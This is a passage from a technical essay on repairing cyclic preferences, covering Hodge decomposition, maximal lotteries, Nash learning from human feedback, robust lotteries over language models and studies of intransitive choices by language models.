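Differences in scores add up to zero around a cycle, while the strengths of the program's preferences add up to 6, so the repair has to remove 6 in total. The sum of squares is smallest when the repair removes the same amount from each preference, which is why the remainders are equal.

B and C now tie, with A below them. The repair has reversed the preference for A over B, erased the one for B over C, and cut the one for C over A from 3 to 1.

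If all three strengths are 1, every score is zero and the remainder is the whole table, so the method leaves A, B and C tied. The repaired program could pick any of them and would not prefer another, but it would have lost all three of its original preferences, whereas reversing one comparison would have kept two.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge whether the ranking is reasonable. On the 1-2-3 menu, the squares of the strengths add up to 14, and the remainder makes up 12 of that, or 86%. They say that data with a large remainder may have no reasonable overall ranking, which is a reason not to use the scores here. They also stress that circles can arise without errors.

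The remainder may affect only some comparisons. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. A program with preferences like these could use the ranking to discard the lower group and a maximal lottery to choose within the upper one.

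### Why C comes out both high and low

Hodge decomposition puts C joint first, but the maximal lottery gives C a probability of only 1/6. An option's score measures how it does against an even draw from the menu, so C gets full credit for beating A by 3. In the maximal lottery, each option's probability depends on the strength of preference between the other two. With s for the scores and 2 for the remainder, the probabilities are in the ratio of these numbers:

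- A: 2 + s(B) − s(C) = 2
- B: 2 + s(C) − s(A) = 3
- C: 2 + s(A) − s(B) = 1

C's own score doesn't appear in C's line. It appears with a plus sign in B's, because B is the option that beats C.

An even draw is a questionable benchmark because the program would rather become B for certain. Adding an option to the list also changes the benchmark. If a copy of A is added, the scores become −1/2 for each version of A, 0 for B and 1 for C, which breaks the tie in C's favour. The *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking, has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the Borda count. If each of the program's twelve tests gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, B and C tie with 13 points each and A gets 10.

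The method can even overrule a Condorcet winner. Suppose the program prefers A to B and A to C, each with strength 1, and B to C with strength 10. There is no circle and A is the Condorcet winner, but the scores are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, so the repaired program would become B. The method changes these preferences because their strengths don't add up as expected utility requires, even though an agent that only wanted to get rid of circles would have no reason to change them.

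### What counts as nearest

The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Jiang and colleagues consider adding up the absolute changes instead of their squares, which makes a method less sensitive to extreme values. On the 1-2-3 menu, the smallest total is 6, and the program can reach it by subtracting any amounts that add up to 6 from its three preferences. Any of the six rankings of A, B and C can then result.

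niplav compares the two methods on preferences without strengths, using criteria modelled on those of voting theory, and finds no clear winner. Both leave orderly preferences alone. Hodge decomposition is fast and gives a single answer if ties are allowed. Counting changes did better, on average, at preserving the parts of small menus where the agent's preferences were already orderly.

Neither method always preserves all of those parts, and niplav proves that preserving them all can take a very large number of rankings. In the earlier example of ten circles, choosing two successors from each circle gives an orderly set of twenty, and there are 59,049 such sets. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each circle, so it preserves at most 2^10 = 1,024 of the sets. Preserving every set in at least one ranking therefore takes at least 58 rankings, and the number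 needed grows exponentially with the number of circles.

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong instead asks which stable preferences an unstable agent would end up with. An agent with limited memory can't consult its whole history at every decision, so it might condense its past choices into a utility function that fits them. Suppose the program starts with A and accepts C, then B, but refuses to return to A because that would complete the cycle. Its choices fit the ranking B, C, A. If it had started with B, they would fit C, A, B, and if it had started with C, they would fit A, B, C. The starting point alone determines which of the three closest rankings the agent adopts, and the condensed utility function makes this accidental result permanent.

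Armstrong's post suggests that the stable preferences an agent ends up with depend on its *meta-preferences*, its preferences about how to decide, and that limits on memory, computing power and foresight may each lead to different results. An agent that nearly maximises one utility function might even become a true maximiser of another, so the post recommends asking whether the stable version would keep whatever made the original design attractive. It doesn't propose a formula for the nearest stable preferences.

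### Lotteries are harder to repair

niplav did not find a satisfactory way to repair inconsistent preferences over lotteries. A table of strengths can't represent all of them. For example, an agent might prefer a 75% chance of x and a 25% chance of y to the reverse, but prefer a 30% chance of x and a 70% chance of y to the reverse. The first preference requires the strength of x over y to be positive, and the second requires it to be negative. Listing every comparison between lotteries would cover such cases, but the list is infinite and may have no pattern that a computer could store. niplav found no method for repairing preferences in that form.

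The program is an easier case because it meets Fishburn's conditions, so its table already determines how it compares lotteries. Hodge decomposition turns the table into utilities of −2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, and expected utility then ranks every lottery. But this repair makes large changes to the program's preferences. For example, the original program is indifferent between A and a lottery that gives B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, while the repaired program prefers the lottery with strength 1.

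Reversing a single comparison leaves more undecided. The ranking B, C, A doesn't determine whether C is better than an even chance of A and B. The old strengths can't determine this either, because no utilities fit them, so the program would have to make up new strengths.

### Reasoning a way out of the circle

For an agent that thinks some options really are better than others, a repair should also respect the agent's beliefs about which ones they are. Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, examined whether a moral agent of this kind can make its preferences transitive by adjusting its confidence in its judgements. He imposed two conditions:

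- The agent prefers whichever act it considers more likely to be the better one.
- Its confidence that one act is better than another is the probability that the act brings the better outcome, ignoring cases in which both bring the same outcome.

In his example, an agent must choose between three acts that will cost 100, 200 or 400 lives, depending on which of three possible states of the world is the actual one:

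| | Probability 4/9 | Probability 3/9 | Probability 2/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Act 2** | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| **Act 3** | 200 | 100 | 400 |

The agent is certain that fewer deaths are better. Act 1 has a better outcome than act 2 with probability 5/9 and a worse one with probability 4/9. Act 2 has a better outcome than act 3 with probability 4/9 and a worse one with probability 3/9. Act 3 has a better outcome than act 1 with probability 3/9 and a worse one with probability 2/9. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, for the same reason as under the probable-winner rule.

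The agent can remove the cycle by becoming less certain of some of its preferences. Suppose it remains sure that 100 deaths are better than 400, but is only 75% confident that 100 are better than 200 and that 200 are better than 400. It then acts like an expected-utility maximiser that values 100, 200 and 400 deaths at 1, 3/4 and 1/2 respectively, and it ranks act 3 first, act 1 second and act 2 last.

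Nissan-Rozen proved that an agent that meets both conditions has orderly preferences over all possible acts only if its confidence follows a strict rule. Let q(x,y) be its confidence that x is better than y. For any three outcomes that it ranks x, y, z,

q(x,z) = q(x,y) + q(y,z) − 1/2.

To see why, take three equally likely states. One act brings x, y and z respectively, and another brings y, z and x. Both acts give each outcome the same probability, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them. Its confidence in x over y, y over z and z over x must therefore average 1/2, which gives the formula. If strength means confidence in excess of 1/2, the formula means that strengths add up, as they do in a table with no circular remainder.

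But confidence can't exceed 1, so the excesses between neighbouring outcomes in a ranking can add up to at most 1/2. The agent's confidence in at least one comparison between neighbours must therefore be 75% or lower with three outcomes, two-thirds or lower with four, and 50.5% or lower with 101. Just imagining another outcome, such as the death of all 700 people in the example, can force the agent to be less sure that 100 deaths are better than 200.

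His earlier working paper, *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010), concludes in its abstract that with infinitely many alternatives, the agent must be indifferent between all but two. The formula doesn't require this. The excesses could be 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/2, and the agent would then rank infinitely many outcomes without a single tie. But the agent couldn't be firmly confident in many comparisons between neighbours. For example, at most five of them could reach 60% confidence.

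This limit applies only if the program's strengths of preference are degrees of confidence. Ordinary strengths of preference have no maximum, so a repaired program could rank a thousand successors and still strongly prefer each one to the next.

A more general difficulty is that reasoning may add preferences without removing any. The program can infer from its preferences for A over B and B over C that it should prefer A to C, but it still prefers C to A. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019), which formalises the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, reports negative results about reaching consistency through reasoning.

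Nissan-Rozen recommends that an agent first re-examine its judgements and look for more evidence. It needn't worry about cycles among acts it can't choose. If its preferences among the acts it can choose are still cyclic, he recommends drawing lots with the probabilities of a maximal lottery, for which he cites Fishburn. In the example, each act beats the next in the cycle by 1/9, so each gets probability 1/3.

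He also describes a case in which any repair looks arbitrary. Three patients need the same kidney. The first is a better candidate than the second, and the second is better than the third. But the third needs a kidney only because he donated one of his to the first, so he has a stronger claim than the first. All three patients accept all three judgements. Dropping one judgement would produce a ranking, but nothing in the case shows which one is mistaken.

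### Choosing between repairs

The program faces the same problem when choosing which of the three closest rankings to adopt. If it compares them by their top successors, its preferences among the rankings are also cyclic, as with the traveller who wanted to become a maximiser. It could draw lots between the rankings, with probability 1/3 for A > B > C, 1/2 for B > C > A and 1/6 for C > A > B. It would then become A, B or C with the same probabilities as in the original maximal lottery, but it would no longer want to reject the result.

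The program could avoid drawing lots if it had a preference about how to repair its preferences. Suppose it also cares about keeping its stronger preferences, which counts in favour of B, C, A because that successor sacrifices only the weakest. If this concern adds more than 1 to the strength of B, C, A over A, B, C, and doesn't weaken the lead of B, C, A over C, A, B, then B, C, A beats both of the others and the program can adopt it without a draw. The program would then be acting for a reason of its own. The rule "drop the weakest preference" gives no such reason to a program that doesn't already care about following it.

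Repair is most attractive if the circle comes from mistakes. niplav cites work by Kirchner, who trained a neural network to recover an ordering from comparisons, 10% of which were random. If the program's preference for A over B were an error of that kind, dropping it would do no harm. But if the preference is genuine, the repaired program will choose B over A even when C is unavailable and there is no circle to avoid.

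A program that expects to make many more choices might give up some of its preferences to get a fixed ranking, since the ranking protects it from money pumps and from changing its mind after a draw. A fixed ranking is much less useful to a program that will rewrite itself only once, into a successor that ranks itself first, and such a program need not give up any of its preferences beforehand.

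## Language models trained towards a maximal lottery

Hodge decomposition replaces cyclic preferences with a score for each option. Developers of language models routinely do something similar with people's preferences between answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they ask people which of two answers they prefer and use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score. They then adjust the language model to favor answers with high scores. A language model is already a lottery over answers, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and then draws one.

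People's judgements of answers can form a cycle even if nobody's own preferences do. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people who rank colours from best to worst:

- Ana: red, blue, green
- Bob: green, red, blue
- Carla: blue, green, red

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. These are Condorcet's circular majorities, with a model's possible answers in place of candidates.

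### One score for each answer

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the probability that someone prefers x to y depends only on the difference between the scores of x and y. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that such scores, like ordinary utilities, can't represent a cycle.

If people have compared every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by how many comparisons they win, which is the Borda count again. Maura-Rivero and colleagues repeat a short proof of this by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The best-fitting scores predict the actual number of wins for each answer, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins. In the example, each colour wins half its comparisons, so all three scores should be equal. In practice, chance differences in the data or training give one colour a slightly higher score. The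 language model then learns to name that colour almost every time, unless something prevents it.

Like Hodge decomposition, these scores can rank another option above a Condorcet winner. Suppose two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins only 6, so red gets the highest score. If green were not an option, blue would win. Even if nobody's preferences change, the result also depends on how often people see each pair. If they compare green with each of the other colours less than half as often as they compare red with blue, blue gets the highest score.

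### Training against an opponent

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the score with a *preference model*, which takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates P(x,y), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y. This model can represent cycles because it doesn't have to reduce each answer to a single number. Ideally, its estimates also don't depend on how often people saw each pair. Training aims to produce a language model whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other language model.

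Subtracting 1/2 from P(x,y) gives a strength of preference, so the training target is a separate maximal lottery over answers for each prompt. Munos and colleagues call this target a *Nash equilibrium*, the term from game theory, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that it is the maximal lottery. The proof counts an indifferent person as half a vote for each answer. Data that record only people's choices give the same result if indifferent people pick each answer equally often.

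Munos and colleagues compare RLHF with the maximal lottery on a population in which 30% prefer answer y to x, 35% prefer x to z, 35% prefer z to y, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. These percentages are one case of their general formula. RLHF always produces x, while the maximal lottery gives x and y probability 35% each and z 30%. If the first group grows to 36% and the other two shrink to 32% each, RLHF always produces y instead, but the lottery's probabilities change only to 32% each for x and y and 36% for z. Munos and colleagues think the lottery better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

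A table of strengths for all possible answers would be far too long to write down, so they approximate the lottery by repeating these steps:

1. The language model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. In their main method, the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the original one from which training began.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
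4. Training makes the first answer more likely if the estimate is above 1/2 and less likely if it is below, with a correction that pulls the model back towards the original.

Training pulls the model towards the original model, either because the preference model is most reliable for answers like those the original gives, or because developers want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. But this pull also changes the target of training. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y, and the original model gives each answer probability 1/2. The maximal lottery gives x probability 1, but if the strength of the pull, τ, is 0.1, the target gives x a probability of only 73%. At τ = 0.01, that probability is more than 99.99%.

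Like the mutations in Brandl and Brandt's urn, the pull stops the probabilities from circling but moves the balance point slightly. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the model's distance from this point, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Halving the pull therefore quadruples the bound. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately, but in a real language model, making one answer more likely usually changes the probabilities of many others.

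Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising texts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. That version was trained against an opponent that was mostly the current model, mixed with a little of the original. When the opponent was the original model alone, the judge preferred the result to RLHF only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show that it is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models of people's preferences. The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. The best version beat all 13 other models in the comparison, so a maximal lottery over the 14 would always choose it. Three lower-ranked models formed a cycle, but two of its three majorities were 50.1% to 49.9%.

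### A test with favourite colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers should replace RLHF with maximal lotteries, which respect majorities and treat cycles in a principled way. To test the cyclic case, they trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer a question about their favourite colour. Each training set contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew two colours and an imaginary person at random, then recorded which colour that person preferred.

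One copy learned by RLHF. Another learned by *self-play preference optimisation*, a relative of Nash learning that Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and gets a reward for each one equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the others. The results were as follows:

| Imaginary population | RLHF | Training towards the lottery |
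|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | Always one arbitrary colour (green in this run) | About 33% each |

The theory predicts these results, but the cyclic test was an easy one. The training towards the lottery included a bonus for spreading probability over several answers, to encourage exploration, and such a bonus favours an even split. The bonus was too weak to stop the model from choosing blue in the first test, but it might still have mattered in a cycle where no colour had an advantage. A cycle with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would be a better test, because the correct probabilities would be unequal. The two copies also had different information, since the lottery copy used the actual percentages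 in the data, while the RLHF copy relied on a reward model that had to learn from them.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the second row as evidence that the lottery is robust to irrelevant alternatives. This is the contraction property again, which covers only options with probability zero. It wouldn't keep the lottery the same if green were removed from the choice facing Ana, Bob and Carla.

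Real prompts have far more than three possible answers, and probably no single answer beats all the others. If someone asks for a summary of the French Revolution, there may be a group of good summaries, each of which a majority prefers to any summary outside the group. A maximal lottery draws only from such a group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also observe that before this training begins, a model that imitates its training text resembles a random dictatorship, a lottery in which each author's chance of being the dictator depends on how much they wrote.

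They acknowledge that it is unclear whether choices between pairs of answers reveal what people want, and that an answer suitable for a comedy show may be unsuitable at work. They also suggest developing a version that keeps adapting as preferences change over time, and mention Brandl and Brandt's urn as a promising model.

### Lotteries for uncertain strengths

The probabilities in a maximal lottery depend on the strengths of preference, which vary with who is judging when the judges are human. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, for lotteries over language models instead of over answers. On websites such as LMArena, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site uses the votes to rank the models by Bradley–Terry scores. A maximal lottery doesn't require a ranking, but Khalaf and colleagues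 show that it can be very sensitive to the mix of voters.

In the paper's example, English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, each by 80% of the votes to 20% (a margin of 0.6). Spanish speakers have the same first two preferences but prefer 3 to 1 by the same margin, so their preferences form a cycle. If 49% of the voters are English speakers, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%. If 51% are English speakers, it gives model 1 a probability of 100%.

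Their alternative, the *robust lottery*, starts from a set of tables of strengths, any of which might be correct. We score each lottery by its lowest expected strength against any option under any table in the set. The robust lottery is the one with the highest score. If the set contains only one table, the robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery.

If any mix of English and Spanish speakers is possible, the robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability 2/3, model 2 with probability 1/3 and never model 3. Its worst score is −0.2, so it wins at least 40% of the votes against any model in either group. Choosing model 1 for certain guarantees only 20%, because Spanish speakers strongly prefer model 3. An even draw guarantees 30%.

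The program could use the same method if it were unsure how strong its own preferences are. Suppose φ(A,B) is 1, but the program can't tell whether φ(B,C) and φ(C,A) are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first case, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in the second. The robust lottery gives them 13/36, 17/36 and 6/36, and its worst score across both cases is about −0.14. The worst score would be −0.17 if the program used the first maximal lottery and the second case were true, and −0.83 if it used the second lottery and the first case were true.

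The robust lottery limits the damage, but whichever table is correct, the program prefers something else to it. A maximal lottery was attractive because nothing is preferred to it. The robust lottery can also randomize because of disagreement rather than a cycle. If two groups disagree equally strongly about which of two options is better, it gives each a probability of one half, even though two options can't form a cycle. Robust lotteries still ignore inferior copies of an option, but they violate population-consistency, one of the two main conditions that single out maximal lotteries.

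Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena, which they grouped by the language of the prompt: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. On the combined votes, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

To check the results, they held back a fifth of the votes. As they allowed for larger shifts in the mix of languages, the win rate rose in the worst-off group and fell modestly in the best-off group. The gap in overall win rate between the votes used for the calculation and the held-back votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2. They report similar tests on three other datasets, including HUMAINE, where they grouped people by ethnicity or political affiliation.

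Some of the differences between groups rest on very few votes. The groups disagree most strongly about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. English speakers preferred Opus 4, while the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this comparison includes only 5 votes on Chinese prompts, 10 on Russian ones and 17 on Polish ones. Khalaf and colleagues prove a bound on how much a robust lottery can lose because of errors in the estimated mix of groups. The bound assumes the strengths within each group are known, so it doesn't cover errors from small numbers of votes on a pair.

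### Cycles in the models' own choices

Language models also make choices of their own when asked to compare two things. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven openly available models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They judged every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the instructions, both orders of the items and random labels.

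Chawla and colleagues used a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity* to separate inconsistency from noise. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking plus independent noise, it should choose x over z at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% would violate the condition without creating a cycle, while a rate below 50% would create a cycle.

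The table gives the average shortfall from this minimum over all sets of three items, in percentage points, after subtracting the shortfall that noise alone would produce. The wording and item order are held fixed, and each number is the median over the eight combinations.

| Model | Cities | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.67 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.68 | 2.14 | 2.40 | 7.76 |
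| Gemma 3 12B | 2.41 | 4.14 | 2.75 | 8.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.12 | 3.08 | 1.13 | 3.29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.33 | 7.71 | 5.77 | 9.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 5.51 | 3.79 | 3.93 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | – | 1.72 | 8.59 |

All of these excesses are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities is tiny. They measure how inconsistent the choices are, not how often they form cycles, but some of the violations are cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

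A cycle in a model's choices may reflect factual errors rather than its values, as with questions about cities, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the condition in 5.7% of all sets of three cities, but in 13.8% of those that included Denver. Some of its answers fit a ranking that puts Denver third, and others fit a ranking that puts it 41st, although its correct rank is 19th. Repairing preferences makes the most sense for errors of this kind.

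Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several orderly rankings and uses one of them for each answer, an idea they call a "parliament of thoughts". This resembles both the committee of tests that could produce the program's cycle and the person who draws a new ranking for each question. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

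The explanation doesn't fit every model. On the moral dilemmas, the method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, yet the model's choices were inconsistent in ways that no single ranking with independent noise could produce. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between questions could look like a mixture of rankings. All seven models are fairly small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

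*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. A model makes two comparisons among three options, and if they imply a ranking, the test checks whether the third comparison agrees. The failure rate is not directly comparable with the share of cycles among all sets of three, because a model that answered at random would fail half of the checks, but only a quarter of its sets would be cycles.

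### Other people's preferences and repeated draws

A model trained towards a maximal lottery draws a new answer each time someone asks, and its lottery is based on people's preferences. If 3,000 people ask the question about colours, about 1,000 will get each colour. The probabilities then act as shares of the answers given, much like the shares in the delegates' budget, and no single draw has to be final. The program, by contrast, draws its successor only once and uses its own preferences.

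People can also be dissatisfied with an answer without having cyclic preferences. If the model says "red", Bob would prefer green and Carla blue, but each would be content with their favourite colour, whereas the program has no favourite. A developer could also avoid the need for a compromise by giving each person a different answer, but the program has to become a single successor.

Developers choose how training changes the language model, and the model's own preferences play no part. The draw happens after training and selects an answer, not a new version of the model. Khalaf and colleagues' lotteries do select models, but only from existing ones, using people's votes or benchmark results to compare them.

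None of these works shows a language model using a maximal lottery to choose changes to itself. Chawla and colleagues measured choices about cities, isotopes, jokes and traffic accidents, so their results don't show whether a model's preferences among its own possible successors would be cyclic.
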